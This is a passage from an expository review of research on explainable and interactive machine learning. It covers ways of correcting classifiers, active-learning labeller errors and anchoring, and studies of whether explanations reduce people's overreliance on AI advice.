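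The paper's estimate of a 52% gain in understanding is probably too high. To measure understanding, the researchers showed everyone three short messages that an imaginary classifier had learned from and asked how it would sort 12 others, and why. Only the editing group also received a chart of the words that were important to this classifier. Most of the gap between the groups came from questions about words with no obvious link to the topic, where the chart would help most. Both groups did badly on questions about the effect of folder size, averaging 1.8 and 0.6 out of 8, although EluciDebug's explanation of every prediction included it.

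The paper also reports that people who understood the classifier better built better ones (ρ = .28, p = .013). This would be the link between understanding and correction that the AuPair experiment tested for and found only weakly. But the calculation pools the two groups, and the editing group scored higher on both measures, so a correlation would appear even if understanding made no difference within either group.

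### Can sensible edits make a classifier worse?

EluciDebug's users started with ten training messages, and they knew far more about hockey than a classifier could learn from those. In *Local Decision Pitfalls in Interactive Machine Learning*, Wu, Weld and Heer (2019) examined what happens when a classifier has more data. They suspected that interactive tools encourage people to fix whatever problem they are looking at, even if the fix makes the model worse overall.

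In one study, 25 people with some training in machine learning were asked to improve a classifier that judged whether film reviews were positive or negative. The classifier had learned from 400 reviews and used about 6,460 words and short phrases as features. Participants saw the 56 most informative features one at a time, with examples of how reviewers used them, and decided whether to keep or remove each one. They also saw the classifier's F1 score with and without the feature, measured on a separate set of 100 reviews. The classifier retrained after every removal.

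On those 100 reviews, average F1 rose from 0.767 to 0.807, but on 2,500 reviews that played no part in the process, it fell from 0.774 to 0.763. The first set was too small to be reliable. Keeping a word rather than removing it typically made a difference of four or five points, which could come from just a handful of the 100 reviews. Someone who bases 56 decisions on such differences will partly fit the classifier to the quirks of those reviews, which is known as overfitting.

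The fall on the larger set was not statistically significant (p = .230), so the experiment shows that the edits failed to help but does not show that they did damage. Participants removed about half of the 56 features. Any damage may have been limited because thousands of other features remained, including phrases containing the removed words.

Whether a word sounded strongly positive or negative influenced participants' decisions about three times as much as the predicted change in F1. A separate experiment with 100 crowdworkers, who saw invented scores, found almost the same ratio. But how a word sounds is not always a good guide to its value to a classifier. Qu, Arguello and Wang give the example of "problems", which predicts a positive product review, perhaps because satisfied customers write that they had no problems. Many users who saw that weight would reverse it, as the user in the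 earlier example did with "job", making the classifier worse.

Wu and colleagues then ran 97,200 simulations with different datasets, algorithms and strategies for choosing edits. In the strategy closest to what people do when shown an explanation, the simulated user takes the most badly misclassified document, changes the features responsible until its label is right, then moves on to the next. The researchers expected this strategy to be the worst, but none of the three had a significant average effect in either direction. The results depended more on the data. Edits tended to help classifiers that had 500 documents to work with and to harm those that had 5,000. They slightly helped classifiers of film reviews and harmed classifiers of tweets and spam.

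These results are compatible with EluciDebug's. An edit helps when it supplies information that the training data lacks, which is likely with ten messages and unlikely with thousands. The kind of edit also matters. EluciDebug's users mostly added words, 34.5 on average, while participants in the film-review experiment could only remove them. Adding "goalie" to a classifier that has never seen the word gives it new information, whereas removing a word from one trained on 400 reviews overrides what it learned from them.

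Showing the weights also creates a problem when users agree with them. If a user sees that "job" counts towards news, agrees and drags the bar higher, the classifier treats the edit as new evidence. But the user may only be repeating what the display showed, in which case the classifier has counted the same training messages twice.

Wu and colleagues suggest giving people an overall picture of the model before inviting them to change it, and asking for judgements that use more of their knowledge, such as whether the training data is any good. EluciDebug's markers for changed predictions give part of that picture by showing that an edit has effects elsewhere, but they don't show whether those effects are improvements. To find out, users have to read the affected messages or test the model on labelled messages they have set aside. The test set has to be large enough to avoid misleading them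 the way the 100 film reviews did.

### Turning corrections into a training penalty

Dragging a bar works for naive Bayes because each word has its own weight. A neural network has no single weight for "job", and it can combine the word with its neighbours in many ways. *FIND* (2020), a method for debugging neural text classifiers, divides the network into a feature extractor that turns a document into a list of numbers and a layer of weights that turns those numbers into probabilities. People can then inspect the learned features and switch off those that look irrelevant.

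Explanatory interactive learning keeps the network's structure but changes its training objective. Teso and colleagues trace the use of explanations in interactive learning back to explanatory debugging. In explanatory interactive learning, the system shows which parts of an input influenced its prediction, and the user marks those that should not have mattered. Suppose a network is trained to recognise diseased leaves from photographs in which the diseased leaves happen to lie on darker trays. It may give the right answers by relying on the trays. Relabelling the photographs would not help, because the labels are already correct, but a user who sees the tray highlighted can mark it as irrelevant.

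Training then minimises a loss with two parts. In a widely used version, known as "right for the right reasons", the loss for one example is

L = −log p(y | x) + λ Σᵢ (aᵢ gᵢ)²

The first term is the usual penalty for giving the correct label y a low probability. In the second, aᵢ is 1 if the user marked input i as irrelevant and 0 otherwise. The gradient gᵢ is the derivative with respect to xᵢ of the sum of the log probabilities of all the labels, and it measures how much the network's output would change if input i changed slightly. The number λ sets how much the user's corrections count compared with the labels. There is usually a third term that keeps the network's weights small.

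Suppose the network's prediction for a leaf is confident, so the first term is 0.20, but one marked pixel of the tray has a gradient of 0.3. With λ at 10, the penalty is 10 × 0.3² = 0.90 and the total loss is 1.10. If training reduces the gradient to 0.1, the penalty drops to 0.10. Without the tray, the network may make a less confident prediction, raising the first term to 0.35, but the total loss still falls to 0.45. Training therefore favours the second version, which has to rely on other evidence, ideally in the leaf.

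The system can also use the same correction to make extra training examples. It copies the photograph several times, fills the marked area with random content and keeps the label, so the tray no longer predicts the label. This works with any kind of learner, whereas the penalty requires one with gradients.

Both methods are less blunt than reversing the weight of "job", because the network is still trained on the labels, which limits the effect of a correction. If the marked feature is needed to predict the labels, the first term of the loss will rise sharply and training will settle on a compromise. But a correction to one photograph still affects the others, since the same weights process all of them, and a user who marks something useful as irrelevant will push the network away from it. The penalty also only discourages the use of marked features, so a network that stops using the tray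 could start using the lighting.

How well editing a model's reasons works in practice depends on who supplies the corrections. *Explanation-Based Human Debugging of NLP Models* (2021), a survey of methods for text, classifies experiments by whether they used selected participants, crowdworkers or simulated users. A simulated user can take its corrections from annotations already in the dataset. Such an experiment tests whether the model can use accurate corrections, but not whether people would provide them.

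Feedback from real users can help a classifier much less than ideal feedback. Wu and colleagues describe research by Das and colleagues in which users told a classifier which words go with which category. Ideal answers, calculated from the data, made it learn faster. Answers from real people helped less, and with some algorithms the classifier did worse than if it had ignored them. People make mistakes even with simple labels. In the 2007 email study, students disagreed with the predicted folder for 28% of messages, and they were wrong in about a fifth of those cases.

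## What should a learner show to someone teaching it by example?

Users can adjust the weight of a word such as "goalie" only if the classifier's features are words. To teach a system to recognise photographs or physical activities, people usually have to label examples one at a time, and what the system learns depends on those labels. A good display can help people label more accurately and show them which examples are missing and when they have given enough.

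### How a learner chooses its questions

In active learning, the learner picks the examples it wants labelled, with the aim of reaching a given accuracy with fewer labels. The most common method is uncertainty sampling, in which it asks about the cases it is least sure of. With two categories, a standard measure of uncertainty is entropy:

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

Here p is the probability that the learner gives to one of the categories. H is 0 when the learner is certain and 1 when it gives both categories equal probability. Suppose an email program estimates that three unlabelled messages are job applications with probabilities of 95%, 80% and 55%. Their entropies are about 0.29, 0.72 and 0.99, so it asks the user to label the third. It then retrains on the answer, recalculates the probabilities and chooses its next question.

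People tend to find these questions hard too, because a message that could go in either folder often looks ambiguous to its owner. Yet Ghai, Liao and colleagues (2020), in *Explainable Active Learning (XAL)*, point out that researchers have mostly tested active learning with simulated users who never make mistakes. They cite earlier work on "proactive learning", which drops four common assumptions about the person answering: that they are always right, that they never tire, that there is only one of them, and that the cost of an answer doesn't matter.

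Real labellers are often inconsistent. In *Community-Guided Learning*, Peebles, Lu and colleagues give the example of phone users who label both eating at home and eating in a restaurant as "dinner", although the two produce very different sensor data. People may also change their idea of a category as they see more examples, a problem that Desmond, Ashktorab and colleagues (2021) call "concept evolution" in *Increasing the Speed and Accuracy of Data Labeling*. Sometimes people lack the knowledge to label correctly. *Maximizing Information Gain in Privacy-Aware Active Learning of Email Anomalies* (2024) reports a case study on spotting unusual emails in which labelling accuracy in the final round was roughly 50%, about what random guessing would produce.

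Other errors follow a pattern. People who train a simulated agent by rewarding and punishing its actions give more rewards than punishments. Amershi and colleagues describe experiments by Knox and Stone in which this habit led many agents to avoid the goal that people were trying to teach. One task was to guide a simulated frog to water. Suppose the teacher's feedback averages +0.3 per step and stops when the frog arrives. A frog that gets there in five steps collects 1.5, while one that wanders for 50 steps collects 15. An agent that maximises its total reward will therefore learn to wander. Knox and Stone designed a learning algorithm that allows for the bias, so they did not have to train the teachers out of it.

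People also use feedback for purposes its designers did not intend. Thomaz and Breazeal asked people to teach a simulated robot to bake a cake. Users dragged the mouse to give positive or negative rewards, which they could attach to an object. They were told that they could not use rewards to tell the robot what to do next, but some tried to anyway, for example by rewarding an empty bowl they wanted it to pick up. The algorithm counted these rewards as feedback on what the robot had already done. After Thomaz and Breazeal changed the interface and algorithm to accept guidance, the robot learned significantly better.

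### Context, predictions and uncertainty

Some mistakes happen because the learner asks its question badly. If an activity tracker shows people a stretch of their own sensor data and asks what they were doing, even they may answer poorly. Rosenthal and Dey (2010), in *Towards maximizing the accuracy of human-labeled sensor data*, chose what to vary in their two labelling studies by looking at what earlier systems had displayed. The common elements were uncertainty, a predicted answer, the amount of context, how detailed or abstract that context was, and a request for further feedback.

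The people who sorted strangers' emails also judged whether strangers could be interrupted, based on information about those strangers' work activities. The researchers checked the answers against what the strangers had reported. Someone labelling their own physical activity, as in the other study, may remember what they were doing and need only a reminder, while someone labelling a stranger's email has only what is on the screen.

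Even so, showing context and a prediction, without uncertainty, worked best in both. The context lets people work out an answer, and the prediction gives them something to confirm or reject. Amershi and colleagues don't explain why uncertainty didn't help. Perhaps labellers who see a figure such as "55% sure" learn that the case is difficult but not why, so they have another number to interpret and no new evidence. The figure could also make them doubt a correct prediction they would otherwise have accepted.

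An active learner that asks only about its least certain cases will show low certainty nearly every time, so the figure does little to distinguish one question from the next. This probably doesn't explain Rosenthal and Dey's result because, as Ghai and colleagues note, participants filled in an offline questionnaire rather than using a working active learner. But it is a reason to expect uncertainty to be even less useful when people use one.

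Desmond and colleagues cite the same studies as evidence that predictions and uncertainty scores both improve accuracy. The two accounts are compatible if uncertainty helps people who would otherwise see very little but adds nothing for people who already have context and a prediction. The studies concern how accurately people label, so they do not show that people should never see uncertainty. Someone deciding whether to act on a prediction may need to know how uncertain it is.

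It may be more useful for the labeller to tell the learner how uncertain they are. *Improving annotator selection in Active Learning* (2025) reviews work in which labels from several people became more accurate when the system took each person's confidence into account. It reports that labellers usually judge their own confidence well, although unskilled ones tend to overestimate themselves. *A Context-Assisted, Semi-Automated Activity Recall Interface Allowing Uncertainty* (Le, Potter and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that combines several of these ideas for people labelling their own activities.

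### Do labellers just accept the prediction?

Once people have seen an answer, they may not think as hard about alternatives. Psychologists call this anchoring. Suppose a labeller working alone gets 70% of an active learner's questions right. The learner asks about its least certain cases, and each has two possible answers, so its own guesses are right about 50% of the time. If the learner shows its guesses and the labeller accepts them without thinking on 30% of questions, the labeller's accuracy falls to 0.7 × 70% + 0.3 × 50% = 64%.

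Meanwhile, agreement between the labeller and the learner rises from 50% to 65%. The learner appears to be doing better because some of its training labels are now copies of its own guesses. Anchoring can also help. If the guesses were right 80% of the time, the same habit would raise the labeller's accuracy to 73%. Anchoring is most dangerous in uncertainty sampling, which selects the cases where the guesses are worst.

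Desmond and colleagues found little sign of anchoring in ordinary labelling, where the system does not pick the hardest cases. They asked 54 crowdworkers to sort customers' messages to a phone company into 21 categories, such as "Network Complaints" and "Swap Device". One group saw all the categories in alphabetical order. The other two groups saw a model's five most probable categories, ranked and with bars showing their probabilities, and could click to see the rest. After 21 practice messages with feedback, everyone labelled 79 more without feedback.

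People with help from a model were 6% more accurate and also faster than those without. Results did not differ significantly between people who had a weak model, whose top choice was right for 44% of messages, and those who had a strong one, whose top choice was right for 59%. Desmond and colleagues take this to mean that labellers can recognise bad suggestions and are unlikely to rely on them too much. But the two models' lists of five were closer in quality than their top choices, containing the right category for 86% and 94% of messages. Much of the benefit may have come from having a shorter list to read, which both groups had. With so few people in each group, the study could also have missed a moderate difference.

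The task also made bad suggestions easy to catch. Someone who reads "Why does my call drop every time I drive to work?" can see that "Return Device" is wrong, however high it is on the list. Labellers have more trouble catching bad suggestions when they can't easily check the answer.

### The experiment on explainable active learning

Ghai and colleagues used a harder task, in which people judged whether each person profiled in a United States census survey earned more than $80,000 a year. The profiles gave details such as age, education and occupation. An active learner picked the profiles by entropy and retrained after each answer. The researchers analysed data from 36 crowdworkers, 12 in each of three conditions. One group saw only the profile, another also saw the model's prediction, and the third saw the profile, the prediction and a bar chart of the five features that had influenced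 the prediction most.

Each participant taught two models, answering 20 questions from each. The early model had learned from two examples and was 50% to 55% accurate. The late model had received correct answers to 200 questions, and its accuracy had almost stopped improving. Participants first practiced on 20 profiles and could consult a sheet of income statistics.

| What people saw | Labels correct: early, late | Labels matching the model's prediction: early, late | Gain in the early model's accuracy |
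|---|---|---|---|
| Profile only | 66.7%, 54.2% | 55.0%, 47.9% | 13.7 points |
| Profile and prediction | 62.1%, 58.8% | 58.3%, 55.8% | 11.7 points |
| Profile, prediction and explanation | 63.3%, 55.0% | 62.9%, 60.0% | 11.8 points |

The display did not significantly affect how much the models improved. The early model improved in all three conditions, while the late model's accuracy changed by no more than 0.2 points in any of them. By then the learner's questions were about people whose incomes were very hard to guess, and participants' answers were only slightly better than chance.

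People's labels matched the model's predictions more often when they could see the predictions, and more often still when they also saw an explanation. Anchoring would produce this pattern, but with 12 people in each group, the averages are weak evidence. A clearer result is that seeing an explanation, compared with seeing the prediction alone, made people who had done well on the practice profiles more accurate and those who had done badly less accurate (p = .03). Those who had done badly also became more likely to agree with the model when it was wrong (p = .05).

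Ghai and colleagues had expected the opposite, that explanations would help people who knew less about the task by exposing the model's faulty reasoning. But people need some knowledge of the task to recognize a fault. Someone who understands incomes can object when a chart shows that the model gives marriage a great deal of weight, while someone who doesn't may see only that the prediction comes with reasons, and find it more convincing.

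Explanations helped people judge whether the model was ready to use. When asked how far they would trust it to classify customers, people who saw explanations distinguished more sharply between the early and late models than those who saw only profiles (p = .03). They trusted the early model less and the late model more, appropriately, since the late model was about 80% accurate and the early one never averaged above 67%. Showing predictions alone did not have this effect. Participants who knew nothing about AI and saw only profiles trusted the models exceptionally highly, with almost nothing to base a judgement on.

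This matters because users of active learning have no obvious point at which to stop. Each question looks much like the one before, and users can't see that the 200th answer contributes less than the tenth. All of the participants' work on the late model was wasted. An explanation that helps people recognise a mature model could save them that effort, even if it doesn't improve the labels.

Explanations also had drawbacks for some people. Only people who knew something about AI reported a higher workload with explanations than with profiles alone, perhaps because they examined the charts more carefully. Satisfaction fell only among those who said they did not enjoy thinking hard. Ghai and colleagues tested several outcomes against several personal traits in a small sample, and many of the p-values are close to .05, so some of these differences may not replicate in a larger study.

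Some participants misread the chart. It had a bar for each of five features and another for the "base chance", which was strongly negative because most people earn less than $80,000. Suppose the five features contribute +1.7 in total and the base chance contributes −2.0. If the features not shown contribute nothing, the total is −0.3, and the model, a logistic regression, converts this to a probability of earning more than $80,000 of 1 / (1 + e^0.3), or about 43%. It therefore predicts an income below $80,000, even though every feature shown raises the probability of earning more. One participant who saw this kind of chart complained that "literally all of the information points to earning more than 80,000".

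The explanations also changed what people wanted to teach. Participants who saw only a prediction mostly commented on the person's job. Those who saw the chart commented on a wider range of features, most often to ask for a change in a weight, which EluciDebug's users could make themselves. This learner could use only the labels, so it ignored the comments. Participants' ratings of the explanations might also have been useful to it. They rated explanations higher when the prediction was right. They may also have rated them higher when they wrongly rejected a correct prediction than when they rightly rejected an incorrect one, though the evidence was weak (p = .10). Training could therefore give less weight to a rejection when the participant rated the explanation highly.

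### When should the learner ask?

Even without an explanation, a learner's question shows the teacher a case that the learner finds difficult. But in the robot experiment by Cakmak, Chao and Thomaz, constant questions worsened teachers' understanding of how the robot was learning, and some said that they "lose track of what they were teaching". A likely reason is that teachers who choose their own examples have to think about what the robot has learned and what it still lacks. When the robot chooses every example, the teacher can answer correctly without keeping track of either. Amershi and colleagues mention that Guillory and Bilmes reported similar findings for a film recommender that used active learning.

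Cakmak and Thomaz found two ways of limiting the questions without slowing the robot's learning. In one, the robot decided whether to ask by taking into account how good the teacher's recent examples were and how likely the teacher was to give a useful one by chance. In the other, it waited until the teacher said, "Do you have any questions?" People preferred the second version because it gave them full control over the questions.

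The kind of question a learner asks also matters. Ghai and colleagues describe work by Cakmak in which people were more receptive to a robot that asked about features and considered it more intelligent. A teacher who is asked "Does the colour matter?" finds out more about what the robot is trying to learn than one who is asked to label another object, and the answer applies to many examples at once.

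### Showing people how the learner is doing

A teacher who picks the examples needs to see the learner's progress, which a stream of questions from the learner doesn't show. In *Human-AI Interaction Design in Machine Teaching*, Taneja, Sikka and Goel (2022) suggest, as a rule of thumb, matching the display to the teacher's task. Teachers selecting examples would see cases chosen by active learning, those labelling in bulk or looking for the model's limitations would see information about the whole model, and those giving detailed corrections would see explanations of single predictions. The paper also warns against giving teachers too much information or too little.

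Fogarty and colleagues compared two ways of showing users a classifier's progress in CueFlik, a tool for training image classifiers by example. The standard display ranks every image by how likely it is to belong to the category, so users see the best matches first but must search a long list to find where the classifier goes wrong. The other display shows only the images rated most and least likely to belong. According to Amershi and colleagues, people with the shorter display judged the classifier's quality faster and trained significantly better classifiers.

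An active learner would not select the best and worst matches for labelling, but an obvious mistake among the best matches shows the user that the classifier has learned the category wrongly. A mistake on a borderline image may mean only that the image is ambiguous. The images that best show progress therefore may not be the most useful ones to label next. A later version of CueFlik summarised the classifier's quality while also offering valuable examples to label, and people trained better classifiers with it than with the best and worst matches alone.

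Watching the output can also show people that their own examples are at fault. With Wekinator, musicians create instruments by pairing gestures with sounds, then test them by playing. Fiebrink and colleagues saw students learn to recognise noise in their examples and record clearer ones. A professional cellist training Wekinator to recognise her gestures discovered that her bowing was less precise than she had thought. An active learner that only requested labels could not have revealed this, because her labels were correct and the problem was in her playing.

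People can also learn from comparing versions of the classifier if they can return to earlier ones. In another study, CueFlik had a visual history and let users undo labels and restore earlier classifiers. Participants took more actions with these features but needed no more time, and their final classifiers were better than those they made without them.

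## When does seeing more of a model make people's decisions worse?

Unlike someone teaching a learning system, a loan officer or content moderator using a finished one usually can't correct it and has to decide case by case whether to accept its advice. Designers add explanations to help people accept good advice and reject bad advice, but an explanation may instead make people more likely to accept the advice whether it is good or bad.

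Suppose a moderator is checking 100 hotel reviews for fakes, and a classifier's advice is right for 80 of them. Without explanations, the moderator accepts 90% of the right advice and 40% of the wrong advice. That gives 72 correct decisions from accepting right advice and 12 from rejecting wrong advice, or 84 in total. Explanations make the advice more convincing, so the moderator now accepts 95% of the right advice and 60% of the wrong advice. The total is still 84 correct decisions (76 plus 8), but the moderator accepts wrong advice in 12 cases instead of 8.

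More generally, if the system is right in a fraction p of cases, and explanations raise acceptance of right advice by a and of wrong advice by b, then with two possible answers

change in accuracy = p × a − (1 − p) × b

In the example, a is 0.05 and b is 0.20, and the two effects cancel out because p is 0.8. The same explanations would raise the moderator's accuracy by almost four points if the classifier were right 95% of the time, and lower it by five points if the classifier were right 60% of the time. In either case, the moderator would be no better at telling right advice from wrong.

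A stricter test of an explanation is whether it helps the person and the system do better together than either would alone, which is called complementary performance. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu et al., 2020) points out that many studies credited explanations with improving decisions even though the pair did worse than the system alone. In one study of fake hotel reviews, people were right 51.1% of the time alone and 74.6% with the classifier's help, but the classifier alone was right 87.0% of the time, so people would have done better to accept all its recommendations.

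### The apartment-price experiments

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested whether people use a model better when it is simple and they can see how it works. Across four experiments, 3,800 people recruited online estimated apartment prices with a model's help. The model was a linear regression, which multiplies each feature by a fixed weight and adds the results. One version used two features, adding $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot. The other used six more, such as the maintenance fee and the distance from the subway. Some participants saw the weights, while others saw only the prediction. Everyone saw all eight features of each apartment, and the two versions gave the same rounded prediction for almost every apartment, so differences in behaviour came from how the researchers presented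 the model.

The first experiment had 1,250 participants, about a fifth of whom had no model. They practiced on ten apartments, with the real prices revealed, and then went through 12 more. Those with a model guessed what it would predict, saw its prediction, and then estimated the price themselves.

People who saw the weights of the two-feature model were the best at guessing its predictions. They also reported more confidence in it than people who saw only the predictions of the eight-feature model, but they did not follow it any more closely on the ten ordinary apartments (p = .5). Following it more closely would have helped, because people with a model estimated prices less accurately than the model did, though more accurately than people without one.

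The last two apartments were unusual so that the researchers could test whether people would notice a large mistake. One, which the researchers invented, had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $700,000 for the two extra bathrooms, as it would for a large family apartment, so its prediction was much too high. People who could see the weights stayed closer to this prediction than people who could not (p = .003), even though the weights showed exactly where the excess came from. The other apartment was real and had one bedroom and two bathrooms. People who saw the weights did not stay significantly closer to the prediction for this apartment, but their price estimates were less accurate in an unplanned analysis.

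| Experiment | Participants | What the researchers changed | Did people who saw the weights correct large mistakes less? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | New York prices | Yes, for the more unusual apartment |
| 2 | 750 | Prices cut to a tenth, closer to the US median | Yes, for the more unusual apartment |
| 3 | 1,000 | People estimated every price before learning of the model | No significant difference |
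| 4 | 800 | Half the participants saw warnings about unusual apartments | Yes without warnings; no significant difference with them |

### Does too much information hide mistakes?

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that people who saw the weights missed the apartment's odd layout because of information overload, with the numbers taking up attention they would otherwise have given to the apartment.

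Anchoring could also help explain the results of the first two experiments, because people's guesses of the model's prediction stayed on the screen while they decided on a price. A learner's guess can anchor someone labelling its examples in the same way. People who saw the weights guessed the inflated prediction fairly accurately, so their anchor was too high. People who did not see the weights seem to have assumed that the model would allow for the layout, so their guesses were lower than its actual prediction and gave them a better anchor. This misunderstanding may be part of the reason they corrected the model more successfully.

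The fourth experiment tested the overload account using only the two-feature model. When an unusual apartment came up, half the participants saw a red message pointing out its odd combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Without the message, people who saw the model's weights again stayed closer to its inflated predictions than people who did not (p < .001). This experiment no longer asked people to guess the model's predictions, so anchoring on their own guesses cannot be the whole explanation. With the message, people corrected the model more, and the effect of seeing the weights disappeared for one apartment (p = .996). For the other, which had three bathrooms in 350 square feet, the effect was no longer significant but may not have disappeared entirely (p = .101).

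This is good evidence that attention matters, but "overload" may be the wrong word when the model has only two weights. Showing people that each bathroom adds $350,000 may draw their attention to the bathrooms and away from the number of bedrooms, which the two-feature model ignores. If so, a warning about the unusual case would help, but a shorter explanation would not. The results for ordinary apartments in the first two experiments are better evidence of overload. People who saw all eight weights were the worst at guessing the model's predictions, followed the model least and made the least accurate estimates, although this too comes from an unplanned analysis.

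### Can explanations improve on a confidence score?

In the apartment experiments, the model was better than the people using it, so they had little to add on ordinary cases. Bansal and colleagues chose tasks on which people and the system were about equally accurate, which gave each more chance to correct the other's mistakes. They recruited 1,626 people for three tasks: judging whether reviews were positive or negative, with one task each for beer and book reviews, and answering logic questions from the American law school admission test. About 100 people completed each version of each task. Some worked alone, some saw the system's recommendation and its confidence, and others also saw an explanation. For the reviews, the explanation highlighted influential words or a telling phrase. For the logic questions, it was a short argument for the recommended answer, written by one of the researchers.

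On all three tasks, people who saw only the system's recommendation and confidence were more accurate than either unassisted people or the system alone. On beer reviews, unassisted people were right 82% of the time and the system 84%, but together they reached 89%. When the system also highlighted the words behind its recommendation, accuracy was 88%, which was not significantly different (p = .24). Adding explanations did not significantly improve accuracy on the other two tasks either.

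As in the moderator example, this overall result combined two opposite effects. Explaining the recommended answer tended to make people more accurate when the system was right. When the system was wrong, they became less accurate on the beer reviews and logic questions. On the book reviews, they did better than people who saw only the confidence score, possibly because most people could spot the system's mistakes. After seeing a few obvious ones, they may have learned to ignore its advice.

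Bansal and colleagues also tried to make people more sceptical when the system was unsure. Their "adaptive" explanations covered only the recommended answer when the system's confidence was high, and the two most likely answers when it was low. People agreed with uncertain recommendations less often, but their accuracy did not significantly improve. In each set of 50 reviews, the low-confidence half contained seven of the system's eight mistakes and 18 correct recommendations, so doubting all 25 helps little unless people can tell which seven are wrong. Replacing the system's highlights on the reviews with ones chosen by a researcher did not significantly help either, so poor explanations were probably not the main problem.

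### How much do explanations help on average?

Explanations add very little to accuracy, according to the largest recent pooled estimate. Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, combined results from 27 articles on explainable AI (XAI), covering tasks in which people choose between set answers. The effects are measured in Hedges' g, the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation of individual scores. Systems with explanations improved accuracy by 0.52 compared with no help, but by only 0.09 compared with the same kind of help without explanations, the latter in data from 7,706 participants. If the standard deviation were 10 percentage points, these gains would be about five points and one point.

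Even the one point may be an overestimate. Studies with a high risk of bias, such as those that did not report how they assigned people to groups, found larger benefits. When Haag left them out, the estimate fell to 0.07 and was no longer statistically significant. Highlighting features, showing similar examples and describing what would change the prediction did not differ significantly in how much they helped. These are averages, though, and a few studies with unusual results accounted for most of the variation.

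Explanations may work better if people find out afterwards whether the advice was right. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) reanalysed a meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone. According to the abstract reproduced by The Living Library, the earlier meta-analysis found that people working with a system did worse on average than the better of the two alone (g = −0.23). In the reanalysis, the shortfall was clear in studies that gave people explanations but no feedback on the right answers (g = −0.31). In studies that gave both, people working with a system tended to do better than either the person or the system alone (g = 0.30), but the uncertainty range was −0.18 to 0.48.

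Learning from feedback could plausibly explain the difference, because users can discover which kinds of explanation accompany mistakes. But only 10 of the 74 studies included conditions with feedback, and none varied it at random, so something else about those studies could be responsible. Good results with explanations also don't show that the explanations caused them. When people judged reviews in a study by Bansal and colleagues, they were told after each one whether they were right. They outperformed the system, but they did just as well without explanations.

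### When is advice cheap to check?

The most developed reply to these disappointing results is that most explanations don't save people any work. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue that people weigh the effort of checking advice against what they would gain by being right. If checking an explanation takes as long as doing the task, they will often accept the advice unchecked.

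The experiment used mazes with four possible exits. A simulated system recommended one exit and was right 80% of the time. Suppose a right answer is worth $1 to someone, and each second of effort feels like losing one cent. Accepting every recommendation loses 20 cents per maze on average. A small maze that takes five seconds is worth solving with or without an explanation, because the effort costs only 5 cents. A large maze that takes 40 seconds costs 40 cents to solve, so the person accepts the recommendation. If the system highlights its path, the person can check it in five seconds and solve the maze only when the path is wrong. The average cost is then 5 + 0.2 × 40 = 13 cents, so checking is better than accepting every recommendation.

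In the first study, with 340 people, highlighting the path reduced overreliance in the largest mazes (50 by 50 squares) but made no notable difference in the medium (25 by 25) or smallest (10 by 10) ones. The researchers had expected a benefit in the medium mazes but not in the smallest. Later studies found that overreliance fell further when a right answer earned more money and when the explanation was easier to check. A highlighted path, for example, is easier to check than a written list of directions, which people have to trace through the maze themselves.

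Explanations were unusually likely to help with the mazes, because the highlighted path went through a wall whenever the recommendation was wrong. Anyone who followed the path would find the mistake. By contrast, the words that a classifier highlights in a review show what influenced the classifier but not whether the review is fake.

Fok and Weld (2023) generalize this distinction in *In Search of Verifiability*, arguing that explanations help people make decisions only to the extent that they let people verify the answer. They compare a good explanation to the solution of a difficult mathematical puzzle, which may take a very long time to find but can be quick to check. Similarly, a supporting passage from a trusted source lets people check a trivia answer. A marked path lets them check that a maze can be solved, but a path that goes through a wall does not prove that the maze has no solution.

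On this view, an explanation's faithfulness hardly matters for individual decisions. A passage that proves an answer is useful even if the system found the answer some other way. But even a perfectly faithful list of the factors behind a loan decision does not let a loan officer check whether the applicant will repay. Many of the tasks researchers study also have answers that nobody can verify at the time. Fok and Weld limit their argument to individual decisions and accept that faithful explanations may help people find faults in a model.

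Fok and Weld support the claim by classifying 29 results from earlier experiments. In 21, the explanation did not allow verification, and people and the system together did not achieve complementary performance, meaning they did not outperform both people alone and the system alone. In three more, including two from Bansal and colleagues, they achieved it but could do so without explanations. In all five cases where the explanation allowed verification, they achieved it. The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld knew the outcomes when they decided which explanations allowed verification. The outcomes are also open to dispute. Fok and Weld count an experiment with a quiz game as a success, but the earlier paper by Bansal and colleagues, which they co-wrote, lists it as a failure because the system outperformed even top players.

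### Asking people to decide first

If the trouble is that people stop thinking once they see advice, a system could make them commit to an answer before showing it. The third apartment experiment did this. Its 1,000 participants estimated the price of all 12 apartments before they heard about the model, then saw its predictions and could revise their estimates. The researchers calculated how far people moved towards the model:

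weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| / |model's prediction − first estimate|

Someone who first says $900,000, sees a prediction of $1.3 million and settles on $1 million has moved a quarter of the way toward the prediction, which gives the advice a weight of 0.25. People who saw the two-feature model's weights moved about as far toward its predictions, by this measure, as people who saw only the eight-feature model's predictions. This time, seeing the weights did not make people significantly worse at correcting either large mistake. They may have noticed the odd layouts while making their first estimates, before they saw any weights that could distract them. But the experiments also differed in other ways, such as how much practice people had, so comparing them does not prove that making an estimate first made the difference.

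Cognitive forcing is psychologists' term for interventions that make people think before accepting advice. Vasconcelos and colleagues describe an experiment in which these interventions, such as making people wait for an explanation, reduced reliance on both wrong and right advice. Participants performed best in the conditions they liked and trusted least, so a service that chose its design by users' ratings might drop the version that worked best.

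Requiring people to make their own judgement first also takes the most effort on the tasks where the maze study found explanations most useful. People would have to solve a 50-by-50 maze before seeing the path that could have saved them that work. The requirement suits tasks that people can do fairly quickly, or where a mistake is serious enough to justify doing the work twice.

### Do conversations and evidence trails do better?

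If people make mistakes because they see too much at once, answering their questions one at a time should help. Aishwarya (2023) tested this in a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, *Interactive Model Explanations for Greater Intelligibility*, with 245 people who judged loan applications with a system's advice. Some got no explanations, some got a dashboard showing several kinds together, and others could ask for explanations in a chat. One version of the chat adapted to the user.

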